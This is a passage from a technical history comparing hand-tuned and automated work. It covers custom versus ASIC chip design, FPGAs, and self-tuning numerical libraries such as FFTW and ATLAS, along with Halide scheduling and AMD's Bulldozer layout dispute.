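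Architecture was the largest cause of the gap. In a pipeline, storage elements divide a long calculation into stages, and the slowest stage limits the clock speed. The ASIC flow allows deep pipelines, so a good ASIC team could close this part of the gap. Clock overhead was harder to reduce. Each clock cycle has to leave time for the storage elements to work and for the clock signal to arrive at slightly different moments across the chip. In a common ASIC this took about 1.0 nanosecond, more than half of a cycle at 550 MHz. Custom methods cut it to about 0.4 nanoseconds.

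Layout, which TimberWolf automated, accounted for a factor of at most about 1.6 in speed. Static logic accounted for a factor of 1.5, which even careful designers could not recover within the ASIC flow.

Chips of the same design vary in speed because of manufacturing variation, which has little to do with design skill. Microprocessor makers test each chip and sell the fast ones at a premium. The maker of an ASIC that sells for a few dollars cannot afford such tests and has to promise a speed that nearly all its chips can reach. The fastest chips from a typical process may run 60 per cent faster than the promised speed. If ASIC makers also sorted their chips by speed, ASICs would look faster without any change in their design.

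### How the power estimates hold up

Chinnery and Keutzer based their power figures mainly on two comparisons. Custom ARM processors, such as DEC's StrongARM, ran two to three times as many instructions per unit of energy as ARM cores that engineers had laid out and optimised for one process. Those cores ran 1.3 to 1.4 times as many as newly synthesised cores, which gives custom processors a total advantage of three to four times over synthesised ones.

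The evidence for the top of the range is weaker. An automatically designed circuit for decompressing video used 1.5 to 2 times the power of two custom circuits, although its manufacturing process was three generations newer. Chinnery and Keutzer corrected for the newer process by assuming that power falls in proportion to transistor size, which gave a gap of 4.3 to 6.6 times.

Much of custom design's power advantage came from its speed advantage. Power rises with the square of the supply voltage, and a lower voltage slows every gate. A designer whose circuit is faster than necessary can lower the voltage until it is only just fast enough. Intel's custom XScale processor ran 1,250 million instructions per second at 1.8 volts. At 1.0 volt it ran 510 million, but executed more than four times as many instructions per unit of energy. An ASIC that barely meets its speed target cannot lower its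 voltage this way. The table's voltage figure relies on spare speed from pipelining, so the voltage and pipelining lines partly count the same saving.

### An ASIC at custom speed

Chinnery and colleagues used a Texas Instruments disk-drive chip to show what careful work within the ASIC flow could achieve. The chip recovers data from the signal picked up by a drive's reading head. It ran at 550 MHz, comparable to custom chips of the same kind, and the team took it from concept to finished circuit in nine months. One filter processed two streams of data in parallel, each at half speed, which doubled the throughput but took roughly twice the area. In another block, the designers reordered the steps of a calculation to take a comparison off the critical path.

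Some of this was effectively hand-tuning. The designers made special storage cells for the critical paths, used a custom-designed selector circuit in the filter, and adjusted the clock network after layout until its signals arrived within 60 picoseconds of one another. The ASIC flow did the rest. The researchers estimated that trying a new architecture took about a tenth as long as in custom design, where engineers have to redraw the layout for each alternative.

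On this chip, the template increased area more than it reduced speed. A custom version of one block, the detector that works out the most likely sequence of recorded data, reached the same speed as the synthesised version in about half the area. When the designers enlarged the custom block to the same area, it ran only 20 per cent faster, although they did not redo its wiring for the larger gates.

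### Datapaths

Automatic placement did worst on datapaths because of their regular structure. A 32-bit datapath consists of 32 nearly identical strips, one for each bit. Bit 7 of one unit's output usually goes to bit 7 of the next, so an expert can lay out a single strip, called a bit-slice, and repeat it 32 times. The data wires run straight along each slice, and the control wires run straight across all of them.

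Placement programs were poor at recognising this regularity. Annealing searches by small random changes, but the regular arrangement appears only when hundreds of cells line up together. The usual objective, a half-perimeter estimate of wire length, also misses much of the damage. Suppose a control wire connects five cells. If they stand in a straight line 10 units long, the estimate and the real wire length are both 10. If they instead zigzag between two rows 2 units apart, evenly spaced along 8 units, the estimate is still 8 + 2 = 10, but the shortest real wire needs a trunk of 8 and two branches of 2, which makes 12. The program scores the two arrangements as equal, although the second uses 20 per cent more wire. A datapath has many such wires, and each misaligned cell can lengthen several of them.

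Andrew Chang showed in the late 1990s that arranging cells in bit-slices used 70 per cent less wire than automatic place and route. Chinnery and Keutzer estimated that this would improve energy efficiency by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4. In a later test on seven signal-processing circuits, bit-slicing with some simplification of the logic raised the clock speed by 22 per cent and cut power by 20 per cent. These slices still used library cells, and fully manual placement and wiring did better by a further factor of about 1.1.

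Chinnery's later estimate that datapath wire lengths differed by a factor of two to three fits Chang's result fairly well. The layout rows of the table allow for a factor of only about 1.6 in speed, so the longer wires clearly did not make whole chips two or three times slower.

### Hand work for critical wires only

In 2000, Chang and William Dally proposed that ASIC designers place only the critical wires by hand and leave the rest to software. The slowest path limits a chip's speed, so work on other paths does not make the chip faster. This way, a small team could get much of the benefit of custom design at a fraction of its cost.

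Selective hand-tuning works only if the team can tell which paths are critical. Rich and colleagues at Intel argued that ASIC designers fell short at this. Large microprocessor projects had more engineers, but Rich and colleagues did not think that explained the gap. In their view, custom teams could predict a chip's real speed more accurately and so spent their effort in the right places.

They gave an example with a clock cycle of 1,000 picoseconds. One path needs 950 for its gates and 100 for the storage element at the end, so it misses the deadline by 50. A second path needs 850 and 100, so it finishes with 50 to spare. However, one gate on the second path has another input whose signal changes slowly. Common timing software combined the worst behaviour of both inputs, which added 200 picoseconds to the path, so it reported a miss of 150. Designers who trusted the report would work on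 the second path, and the chip would get no faster.

Smaller uncertainties have the same effect when many paths are close to the limit. In another of the Intel team's examples, five paths appear to be the slowest, but if the clock may arrive 40 picoseconds early or late, any of 31 paths could be the one that limits the chip. Fixing the five might not help, and fixing all 31 could take more resources than the team has. These numbers are illustrative, and measurements from finished chips would make the argument stronger. The argument still helps explain why ASIC teams made little use of expensive custom techniques available to them.

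Rich and colleagues also described how engineers deal with a new source of uncertainty as clocks get faster. Engineers ignore it while it is small, then add a safety margin to every path. Later they analyse the critical paths by hand, then fix them by hand, and after that write software to do the analysis. Rich and colleagues thought many design teams got stuck at the manual analysis for lack of staff. On this account, faster chips keep creating new hand work for automation to take over.

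### FPGAs, the most restrictive template

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) takes the template idea further. The manufacturer makes the whole chip in advance, and the customer's software only sets switches on it. Most of the logic sits in lookup tables connected by programmable switches. A table with four inputs stores 16 bits, one for each combination of inputs, so it can reproduce any small circuit with four inputs and one output. The customer doesn't need a custom set of masks, the patterns used to print a chip's layers. A set cost about a million dollars in the mid-2000s. However, a circuit of a few gates occupies a whole table, and its signals pass through many switches.

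Kuon and Rose compared FPGAs with standard-cell chips by running the same circuit descriptions through automated tools for each. They excluded any circuit whose two versions differed by more than 5 per cent in their number of storage elements. They ran the FPGA software five times per circuit from different random starting points and kept the fastest result, and they set the standard-cell tools an unreachable 2 GHz target to make them optimise for speed. For circuits that used only lookup tables and storage elements, the FPGA version took up on average 35 times the area of the standard-cell version. Its critical path delay was three to four times as long, and it used about 14 times the switching power.

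The researchers did not hand-tune the circuits on either side of the comparison. They also left out the circuitry that connects a chip to the outside world and the waste when a design fills only part of an FPGA. Earlier estimates of the area gap ranged from about 7 to 88 times, and the highest came from a single small block.

Kuon and Rose cite estimates that custom chips run three to eight times as fast as standard-cell chips, which in turn run three to four times as fast as FPGAs. Multiplying the two ranges would make an FPGA 9 to 32 times slower than a custom chip, but the ratios come from different circuits, so the real figure for any one job could lie outside that range.

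FPGA makers have narrowed the gap by including multipliers and memories as fixed circuits, which customers can connect but not alter. When Kuon and Rose's test circuits could use them, the average area gap fell from a factor of 35 to as little as 18. They estimated that a design made up largely of such blocks might bring it below five.

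## Self-tuning libraries and the code experts still write by hand, 1997 to 2025

The first Fortran compiler nearly matched hand coding on a computer with no caches or vector instructions. By the late 1990s processors had two or three levels of cache and worked on several instructions at once, which made the compiler's job harder, and compiled kernels fell behind those written by experts. Yotov, Li and colleagues, in *Is Search Really Necessary to Generate High-Performance BLAS?*, treated it as accepted fact that compilers could not match hand-tuned code even on matrix multiplication. As late as 2012, *Reliable Generation of High-Performance Matrix Algebra* found that optimising compilers often reached only a quarter of the speed of hand-optimised code.

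### Why compilers fell behind on kernels

Whaley, Petitet and Dongarra (2000), in *Automated Empirical Optimizations of Software and the ATLAS project*, gave two reasons why compilers fall short of hand-tuning. Users will not wait days for a program to compile, and a compiler has limited information about both the program and the machine. That information matters because tuning choices affect one another.

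Loop unrolling copies the body of a loop several times so that the processor spends less time counting and jumping. On Intel's Itanium 2, Yotov and colleagues timed a kernel that multiplied blocks 80 numbers wide, and the instruction cache had room for about nine copies of the loop body. Unrolling by six took eight copies, six for the main loop and two for the remainder, because 80 = 13 × 6 + 2. Unrolling by seven left a remainder of three, so it took ten copies, which overflowed the cache and slowed the kernel sharply. Unrolling by eight left no remainder and was fast again. The best amount of unrolling therefore depended on the block width, which depended on the size of a different cache.

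A compiler must also produce correct code for every input. Suppose a routine sets each entry of one list to the matching entry of a second list plus one. A vector instruction could handle eight entries at once. However, a caller might use the same list of zeros for both, with the output starting one place after the input, so that each step uses the result of the step before. Processing the entries one at a time then gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, while the vector version reads eight zeros and writes eight ones. The programmer may know that no caller will do this, but the compiler often cannot prove it and keeps the slow version. Yotov and colleagues pointed out that the writer of a matrix library does not have this problem, because the calculation is always the same.

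### Blocking a matrix multiplication

The most important change that compilers failed to make was blocking. To multiply matrices A and B, a program combines each row of A with each column of B. If the matrices have 1,000 rows and columns and the cache holds 10,000 numbers, a program without blocking needs all million entries of B for each row of A. They do not fit in the cache, so the program fetches them from main memory for every row, which adds up to a billion fetches.

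Blocking cuts the matrices into squares and treats each square as if it were a single entry. With two squares per side, the top left square of the result is

C₁₁ = A₁₁B₁₁ + A₁₂B₂₁

With 50-by-50 squares, each matrix has 20 squares per side. Three squares, one from each matrix, hold 7,500 numbers and fit in the cache together. The program multiplies 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 pairs of squares and fetches at most 7,500 numbers for each pair, or at most 60 million in all. It does the same billion multiplications with about a seventeenth of the fetches. Real caches fetch several neighbouring numbers at a time, which lowers both counts.

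The smallest cache needs to hold only one square of A, two columns of B and a few entries of C. Whaley and colleagues called it a common misconception that all three squares should fit. In a cache of 2,048 numbers, fitting all three would limit the squares to a width of 26, whereas the looser requirement allows 44.

Registers need the same treatment on a smaller scale. If the innermost step works on a block of *m* by *n* results, it needs about

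*m* × *n* + *m* + *n*

registers. A processor with 32 registers can manage a 4 by 4 block, which needs 24, but not a 5 by 5 block, which needs 35.

### Programs that time their own code

Experts tuning code by hand used what they knew of a machine to narrow the options, then wrote several versions and kept the fastest, according to Whaley and colleagues. Researchers automated this process in the late 1990s.

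FFTW was the first successful self-tuning library that Whaley and colleagues knew of. It computes the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. The standard fast method splits a transform of size N₁ × N₂ into smaller transforms of sizes N₁ and N₂. There are many ways to do this. For example, a transform of size 1,024 could first be split as 32 × 32 or as 4 × 256. *The Fastest Fourier Transform in the West* (Frigo and Johnson, 1997) describes a program called the planner, which times the alternatives on the user's own machine. To keep the search short, Frigo and Johnson assumed that the best plan for a small transform is still the best when that transform is part of a larger one.

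A second program generated long stretches of C code for the smallest transforms, including sizes that would be impractical to write by hand. On an IBM workstation, FFTW matched or beat IBM's tuned library, and for large transforms it was about three times as fast as most of the free programs. On a Sun machine in double precision, it was faster than Sun's library for large transforms but slower for sizes between 128 and 2,048.

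Frigo and Johnson also found that such timings can be fragile. On one Pentium Pro computer, adding a single line to FFTW slowed an unrelated program almost twentyfold, so they published no results from that machine. *The Design and Implementation of FFTW3* later described the third version of FFTW as competitive with hand-optimised libraries.

ATLAS did the same for matrix routines. During installation it measured the size of the smallest cache by timing memory reads over smaller and smaller ranges. It counted the registers by running code that needed more and more of them until the speed dropped. It then generated C code with different block sizes, register blocks, amounts of loop unrolling and instruction orders, timed each version and kept the fastest. This took one to two hours for each level of numerical precision, while tuning a library by hand typically took a specialist months.

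Automation also made retuning easier. When Sun's UltraSPARC processor was new, the GCC compiler could use only 16 of its 32 registers for this arithmetic. Once a later version of GCC could use all 32, ATLAS needed only another installation run to use them.

Whaley and colleagues timed ATLAS on 13 processors with 500 by 500 matrices and compared it with the manufacturer's own library where one existed. ATLAS did worst on the UltraSPARC, where Sun's matrix multiplication was clearly faster. Even there, ATLAS's other matrix routines compared well with Sun's, because Sun had tuned some routines much more carefully than others. On a DEC processor that they considered more typical, ATLAS's and DEC's multiplication routines were close to equal in speed.

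### Goto's hand-written kernels

Markoff (2005) profiled Kazushige Goto, who wrote matrix kernels by hand, in the New York Times article *Writing the Fastest Code, by Hand, for Fun*. HPCwire's *The Human Code* (2006) describes Goto planning each kernel with pencil and paper, and reports gains of several per cent on Linpack, the standard supercomputer test, and up to 50 per cent in some scientific programs. *Goto Leads to Faster Code*, a Slashdot post by pdoubleya about the profile, reports that 4 of the world's 11 fastest computers used Goto's library. At the University at Buffalo, the library raised a supercomputer's speed from 1.5 to 2 trillion operations a second, out of a theoretical maximum of 3 trillion. Jack Dongarra, a creator of ATLAS, told people that "if they want the fastest they should still turn to Mr. Goto".

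Goto's advantage came partly from a different plan for using memory. ATLAS sized its blocks mainly for the smallest cache. Goto and van de Geijn, in *Anatomy of High-Performance Matrix Multiplication*, observed that processors could read from the larger second-level cache nearly as fast as they could do the arithmetic, so the main block could sit there and be much bigger. For a block of *m* rows and *k* columns, the number of arithmetic operations per access to main memory is about

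2*mk* / (2*m* + *k*)

For a square block 40 wide this gives about 27 operations, and for one 200 wide about 133.

Block size was also limited by the small table in which a processor keeps the locations of recently used pages of memory. When a page is missing from the table, the processor stops until it has looked the page up, and fetching data early cannot hide this delay. On a Pentium 4 of the time, the table covered about 256 kilobytes, while the second-level cache held 2 megabytes. Goto's code therefore copied each block into one continuous stretch of memory to use as few table entries as possible.

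ATLAS could not have found this plan because its designers had not included it among the options. Its search also did not try blocks more than 80 numbers wide. The best width on one DEC processor was 88, and on several other machines Yotov and colleagues found that blocks sized for a larger cache would have been faster.

Other libraries adopted Goto's method, and Goto and van de Geijn noted that Intel's and IBM's libraries already used very similar techniques. Smith and van de Geijn wrote in *The MOMMS Family of Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2019) that the method had guided practical matrix multiplication for almost two decades.

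### Replacing the search with formulas

Yotov and colleagues tested whether ATLAS needed its search. They kept its code generator but replaced the search with formulas that calculated block sizes and other settings from facts about the machine, such as cache size and number of registers. The search took between 8 minutes and more than 8 hours on their ten machines, and the formulas took no measurable time. The table shows five of the machines, and every comparison is with code that ATLAS generated and chose by search.

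| Processor | Code from formulas | After correcting the formulas | Expert code |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Power 3 | 3% slower | – | about equal |
| Pentium III | 6% slower | slightly faster | 1.2 times as fast |
| Sun UltraSPARC IIIi | 17% faster | – | 1.5 times as fast |
| Pentium 4 | 40% slower | 3% slower | 2.2 times as fast |
| Intel Itanium 2 | 55% slower | about equal | faster |

The formulas produced faster code than ATLAS on the Sun machine because ATLAS had measured the machine's cache as 16 kilobytes instead of 64 and so tried only small blocks. They produced much slower code on the Itanium because they sized blocks for the smallest cache, which on that processor cannot hold floating-point numbers.

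The search's oddest result came on AMD's Opteron, which had eight registers available. It selected a register block that should have needed 13 and a setting meant for processors with a combined multiply-and-add instruction, which the Opteron lacked. The resulting code was much faster than the formulas' version. The settings had led GCC to reorder the instructions so that they needed only eight registers, and the processor's hardware kept the arithmetic from stalling. After working this out, Yotov and colleagues added a rule for such processors, and the formulas' code caught up in speed.

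In the last column, automation was still behind. ATLAS's generator could not produce the Pentium 4's vector instructions, so its code ran at about 1.5 billion operations a second, against 3.3 billion for kernels that experts had contributed. ATLAS also shipped with those kernels and used them wherever they were faster, so its speed could come from hand-tuning. Goto and van de Geijn's own comparison used ATLAS with assembly kernels. A figure for ATLAS therefore measures automation only if it excludes the contributed code, as Yotov and colleagues' figures do.

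Newer libraries need experts to write only one very small kernel per processor, and they use formulas to calculate the sizes of the surrounding blocks. Researchers have also built a generator that produces vector kernels competitive with hand-written ones, and language models have since begun to write kernels.

### The Ninja gap

Experts like Goto work on matrix multiplication because so many programs use it. Satish and colleagues examined more ordinary kernels in *Can traditional programming bridge the Ninja performance gap for parallel computing applications?* (2012). The "Ninja gap" is how many times faster the best code an expert can write runs than plain C or C++ code. They measured it on 11 kernels, including sorting, fluid flow, option pricing and medical scan reconstruction. They wrote the expert versions themselves and checked that these were about as fast as the best published results,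 so the expert baseline is unusually strong.

On a six-core Intel processor, expert code ran 24 times as fast as plain code on average, and up to 53 times as fast. On an older two-core processor, the average was 7 times. Much of the gap came from hardware that plain code left idle. Six cores, each able to work on four numbers at once, could in principle account for a factor of 24 by themselves.

Satish and colleagues then improved the plain code in two steps. They first added short hints that told the compiler which loops it could safely split between cores or run with vector instructions. The compiler could not work this out for itself, and the hints cut the average gap to about threefold.

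The second step changed how the programs stored and used their data. If a program stores points in space as x, y, z, x, y, z and so on, a vector instruction that needs four x values has to collect them from four places. Storing all the x values together, then all the y values, avoids this. Such changes made the programs 1.4 times as fast on average. Blocking sped them up by a further factor of 1.6 on average, and by up to 4.3 on two fluid-flow and grid kernels. Sorting and tree searching needed different algorithms.

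After these changes, the average gap was 1.3 times, and no kernel's gap was larger than 1.6. On an Intel chip with about 60 cores, the average gap was 1.2 times, so the improvements carried over to very different hardware. On one grid kernel, the improved, compiled code ran about 1.3 times as fast as published code from a self-tuning program.

Satish and colleagues said the changes took little effort, but they had already written the expert versions and knew which changes would help. A programmer without that knowledge would take longer to find them. The results suggest that by 2012 experts gained more from rearranging data and algorithms than from choosing instructions, at least on kernels with regular, parallel work.

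### Halide's schedules

Rearranging a program by hand is slow and easily introduces errors. In Halide, an image-processing language that researchers at MIT and elsewhere introduced in 2012, the programmer writes the algorithm, which defines the value of each pixel, separately from the schedule, which sets the order of the work, what to store and what to recalculate. The programmer can then tune the program's speed by changing the schedule, without affecting the resulting image.

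For example, a simple blur averages each pixel with its left and right neighbours, then averages each result with those above and below. On an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, one schedule finishes the whole first step before starting the second. It calculates each sideways average once but must store a million of them, which may not fit in the cache. Another schedule stores nothing and calculates each sideways average three times. A third works in strips of 32 rows. Each strip needs 34 rows of sideways averages, so this schedule does about 6 per cent more work in the first step but stores only 34,000 numbers at a time. Real image programs have dozens of steps and far more possible schedules.

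Halide's early users wrote schedules by hand, and its developers later added a program that chose them automatically. Adams and colleagues built a better one, described in *Learning to Optimize Halide with Tree Search and Random Programs* (2019). They timed hundreds of thousands of random programs and schedules and used the results to train a model to predict running time. A search then used the predictions to pick schedules for real image-processing and machine-learning programs. With these schedules, the programs ran almost twice as fast on average as with those from Halide's existing automatic scheduler, and more than twice as fast when the system could also time candidates on the real machine.

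The new scheduler was also the first to outperform human experts significantly on average. The experts wrote schedules in Halide, much as Intel's engineers had arranged the same standard cells as TimberWolf, and could not write their own assembly code. The comparison therefore shows that the system overtook experts at scheduling, but not whether it would beat the best hand-written version of each program.

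### What experts still wrote by hand in 2025

Video software still contained a lot of assembly in 2025. Most of the source code of dav1d, a widely used decoder for the AV1 video format, is assembly, and the developers of FFmpeg, a toolkit used by many video programs, keep adding more. A decoder repeats a few dozen small operations on blocks of pixels for every frame. Each pixel value takes one or two bytes, so a 512-bit vector instruction can process up to 64 of them at once. The operations often mix number sizes and limit results to a fixed range in ways that compilers translate poorly. The format specifies the decoder's output exactly, so developers can check an assembly routine against a C version bit by bit.

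In July 2025 FFmpeg's developers announced that new assembly code ran one function about 100 times as fast as the C version. Ratios this large come from comparing wide vector instructions with compiled code that handles one or a few pixels at a time. Processing 64 pixels per instruction could account for most of the speedup. The gap would be smaller if the programmer had rearranged the C code to suit the compiler, as Satish and colleagues did with their kernels.

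The figure also applies to only one function, as FFmpeg's developers pointed out. As with the Multics supervisor, the gain for the whole program depends on how much of the running time that function takes up.

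## Processor makers give up most hand layout, 2005 to 2018

Until about 2005, engineers at Intel, AMD and IBM drew at least the critical parts of their fastest chips by hand. Between then and about 2018, they handed most of the logic to synthesis and automatic layout, and kept hand work for memories and a few critical paths. Similarly, video developers could limit assembly to a few small routines because compiled code ran the rest of the program well enough.

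### Toshiba's synthesised Cell unit

The Cell processor in Sony's PlayStation 3 contained several identical arithmetic units called streaming processing units (SPUs). The original SPU, made in a 90-nanometre process, was mostly a full-custom design. Its designers built it from blocks of a few thousand transistors and used dynamic logic for 19 per cent of it.

In 2007 Toshiba presented a 65-nanometre, 4 GHz SPU that software had synthesised, placed and routed. According to Chinnery, it was 12.5 per cent faster and 30 per cent smaller in area than a custom version in the same process. The engineers were about four times as productive, and the blocks they gave the tools were 10 to 100 times larger.

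A change of shape explains much of this. The custom SPU was tall and narrow, and Toshiba made its version square. Chinnery credited the square floorplan with all of the area saving, as well as 30 per cent shorter wires and 10 per cent better timing. If the better timing went entirely into clock speed, the other changes added only about 2 per cent to it (1.125 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 1.02). In the old shape, the automated version would then have roughly matched the custom one.

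A custom team could also have drawn a square SPU, but it would have had to redo a large amount of hand layout, while Toshiba's engineers could change the outline and rerun the tools. Some of the floorplan gain is therefore due to automation if the two methods are compared at equal effort, but none of it is if they are compared by the best result each could reach.

The tie still depended on skilled engineers. Toshiba's team used a clock mesh, a custom technique, to keep the clock's arrival time within 20 picoseconds across the unit. They chose a library of taller cells that was 15 per cent faster than a shorter one, and gained another 10 per cent by doubling the width of critical wires. With the tools' ordinary settings, the automated SPU would probably have trailed.

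Toshiba made more modest claims in its own summary, *A Design Methodology Realize an Over GHz Synthesizable Streaming Processing Unit*. It aimed for a design that would be easier to move between manufacturing processes "with small performance reduction", and reported a 20 per cent saving in logic area beyond what the newer process provided. The two accounts may use different baselines. In one experiment, the original 90-nanometre hardware had reached 5.6 GHz at 1.4 volts, while Toshiba's version ran at 4 GHz at the same voltage, although makers cannot promise speeds as high as a laboratory maximum. The evidence for smaller area and less labour is therefore stronger than the evidence for higher speed.

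### The Bulldozer dispute

AMD's Bulldozer processor, which went on sale in late 2011, became the best-known example for critics of automation. Chips and Cheese's *Bulldozer, AMD's Crash Modernization* (2023) describes it as slower than its predecessor when using a single core and about as fast when using many, even though it had two more cores. Bulldozer also drew more power at full load.

APH Networks' *Ex-AMD Engineer Explains Bulldozer Fiasco* (2011) was one of several press reports that attributed Bulldozer's failure to layout. They quoted a forum post by Cliff Maier, who had run AMD's design flow before leaving the company some years earlier. Maier wrote that management had made engineers stop hand-crafting processors to make it easier to work with AMD's graphics-chip teams. He had also tested the alternative by asking tool vendors to design blocks such as adders and multipliers, with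 no time limit. The vendors' blocks were always 20 per cent bigger and 20 per cent slower than AMD's own. They also suffered from electromigration, in which current gradually moves the metal of a wire until the wire fails.

Maier's test was fair in that the vendors knew their tools and had no deadline, but Maier did not say how many blocks there were, when the tests took place or how the speeds were measured. Adders and multipliers are also datapaths, the circuits on which automatic placement did worst. The test could not cover Bulldozer itself, which was still in development when Maier left. Maier had predicted before the launch that the chip would disappoint, and the press later treated the prediction as an explanation. Guru3D's *Former AMD engineer talks about Bulldozer* reported that AMD did not comment.

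In August 2012 AMD's technology chief, Mark Papermaster, presented a case in which automated layout appeared to do better than hand layout. Engineers had drawn part of Bulldozer's floating-point unit by hand for a 32-nanometre process. AMD rebuilt the same part with automated tools and a high-density cell library from its graphics chips, and the new version took up 30 per cent less area and used 30 per cent less power, according to The Register's *AMD CTO spills 'Steamroller' core specs*.

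The rebuilt unit could not reach as high a clock speed. *AMD's Steamroller Detailed* (Shimpi, 2012) reported AMD's argument that the loss would not matter in a laptop, which overheats before it reaches its maximum speed. AMD expected such chips to use 15 to 30 per cent less energy per operation.

The demonstration changed both the cell library and the placement method. A high-density library has smaller cells than one built for speed, so it would probably have saved area under hand placement too. The baseline was also only partly hand-drawn. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Explains Advantages of High Density (Thin) Libraries* quotes AMD describing its 32-nanometre chips as a mixture of automatic place and route and hand-placed cells. SemiAccurate's *A brief look at AMD's Steamroller core* asked why, if changing the library saved so much, AMD had not tried it years earlier. One plausible answer is that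 AMD wanted high clock speeds in its desktop chips.

AMD used the high-density library in a 2015 processor core called Excavator. TechPowerUp's *AMD's Excavator Core is Leaner, Faster, Greener* (2015) reports that an Excavator module was 23 per cent smaller than a module of its predecessor, Steamroller, made in the same 28-nanometre process. According to AnandTech's *Efficiency and Die Area Savings*, the Excavator module was better than Steamroller's below about 20 watts and worse above that. At 15 watts it used at least 10 per cent less power at the same clock speed, or ran 5 per cent faster on the same power.

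Excavator, too, changed more than the library. AMD replaced the thick, tapered upper wires of its earlier processors with thinner ones like those in its graphics chips, which The Register (2015) described as trading speed for space. PC Perspective's *AMD Details Carrizo Further* (2015) judged that a desktop version would struggle to reach 4 GHz. AMD also said that a new system for adjusting the voltage while the chip was running cut power use by up to 30 per cent.

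| Comparison | Same on both sides | Different | Result for the more automated design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba's SPU, 2007 | Function, 65 nm process | Layout method, floorplan shape | 12.5% faster, 30% smaller |
| Maier's blocks, before 2011 | Function of each block | Layout method, design team | 20% slower, 20% bigger |
| AMD's floating-point unit, 2012 | Function, 32 nm process | Layout method, cell library, peak speed | 30% smaller, 30% less power, lower peak speed |
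| Excavator and Steamroller, 2015 | 28 nm process | Cell library, wiring, voltage control, parts of the architecture | 23% smaller, better only below about 20 W |

Maier's figures and AMD's can therefore both be right. Maier compared blocks that AMD's engineers had built for speed, while in its demonstration AMD gave up peak speed to save area and power.

Neither result shows why Bulldozer did badly, and there are good explanations unrelated to layout. Bulldozer's cores came in pairs that shared the hardware for fetching and decoding instructions. By Shimpi's count, an eight-core Bulldozer could decode 16 instructions per clock cycle, compared with 24 for a six-core Intel chip. SemiAccurate called the shared decoder the main problem and thought the clock speed was fine. AMD gave each core its own decoder in Steamroller and predicted about 30 per cent more operations per cycle. Chips and Cheese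 also noted that each Bulldozer core had only two units for common integer operations, while most processors that decode four instructions at once had three or more.

If poor layout hurt the chip, it most likely did so by limiting clock speed. Dietz, Fischer and colleagues (2011) reported in *Design solutions for the Bulldozer 32nm SOI 2-core processor module* that AMD had cut the gate delays in each clock cycle by more than 20 per cent to reach higher speeds. A former AMD engineer told Chips and Cheese that the company struggled to keep clock speeds up in the 32-nanometre process and cut features as a result. Slower circuits from automatic layout may have contributed, but so may the process itself. PC Perspective's *Integer Scheduler and Execution Unit* (2011) reported that the parts of the integer unit AMD had built from standard cells ran at the same speed as the rest of the chip, 3.5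 GHz or more, which is evidence against the layout explanation. To measure the effect of layout, AMD would have had to lay out the same architecture by hand and automatically, then compare the speeds of the two chips.

### The gap in 2013

Chinnery's 2013 review estimated that custom designs were less than twice as fast as automated ones, compared with three to eight times as fast around 2000. It distinguished a typical ASIC from an excellent one, whose designers use the best available tools and techniques. Like the earlier estimates, the table breaks the gap down by cause, here for chips with a tight speed target.

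| Cause | Speed, typical | Power, typical | Speed, excellent | Power, excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microarchitecture, including pipelining | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Clock network and registers | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Logic style | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Logic design | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mapping logic onto library cells | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Floorplanning and placement | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
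| Cell design, cell sizes and wire sizes | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Voltage scaling | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Process technology and variation | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

An excellent ASIC lost no speed on five of the nine lines. The logic-style loss was the same for both kinds of ASIC because neither could use the custom designer's special circuits. It had shrunk from the factor of 1.5 estimated a decade earlier, partly because custom designers had given up some of their advantage. The fastest transistors leak too much current for dynamic logic, and by 2013 designers mostly confined it to memory blocks.

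Newer manufacturing processes also restricted designers in other ways. Intel's 22-nanometre transistors were built on fins, and designers could use only whole numbers of fins, so transistor sizes came in coarse steps. Below that size, manufacturers had to print the finest wires in two passes, which complicated custom layout so much that engineers generally had to base it on cells. The gap between automated and custom design therefore narrowed both because tools improved and because custom design became more restricted.

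### A worked example of clock overhead

The clock and register line of the table is easy to check by hand. Each pipeline stage takes

clock cycle = logic delay + timing overhead

The overhead consists of register delays and the unevenness of the clock signal. Chinnery measured all delays in fanout-of-4 units and compared three designs with 12 of these units of logic per stage.

| Fanout-of-4 delays | Typical ASIC | Excellent ASIC | Custom |
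|---|---|---|---|
| Register delays | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Clock skew and jitter | 6.9 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Total overhead | 10.0 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| Logic | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Clock cycle | 22.0 | 16.9 | 14.5 |

The custom chip's clock is about 1.5 times as fast as the typical ASIC's (22.0 ÷ 14.5) and about 1.17 times as fast as the excellent one's (16.9 ÷ 14.5). Chinnery gave 1.6 and 1.15. The 1.6 allows for stages of unequal length, which can add another 10 per cent. If that 10 per cent applies to the logic, the typical ASIC's cycle becomes 23.2 and the ratio is 1.6.

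The logic is identical in all three designs, so the whole difference comes from registers and the clock, mostly from clock skew (differences in arrival time between places on the chip) and jitter (differences between one cycle and the next). An ASIC team could recover most of this loss with a better clock network, without drawing any logic by hand.

The gap also depends on the speed target. With the same overheads and only 6 units of logic per stage, the typical ASIC has a cycle of 16.0 units and the custom chip 8.5, so the custom chip is 1.9 times as fast. With 30 units per stage, it is only 1.2 times as fast. Makers of very fast processors therefore had more reason to keep custom design than makers of slower chips.

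### Why the factors do not multiply

For a typical ASIC, these factors multiply to about 24 for speed and more than 200 for power. Like the products of the estimates from around 2000, these are far larger than any measured gap. Chinnery warned that the factors do not multiply, for two reasons that the timing example helps to show.

Some improvements affect only part of the clock cycle, so the overall speedup from each depends on the rest of the design. If a faster circuit style cuts the logic in a stage from 12 units to 10, a factor of 1.2, the cycle in the typical ASIC falls only from 22 units to 20, a factor of 1.1, because the 10 units of overhead stay the same.

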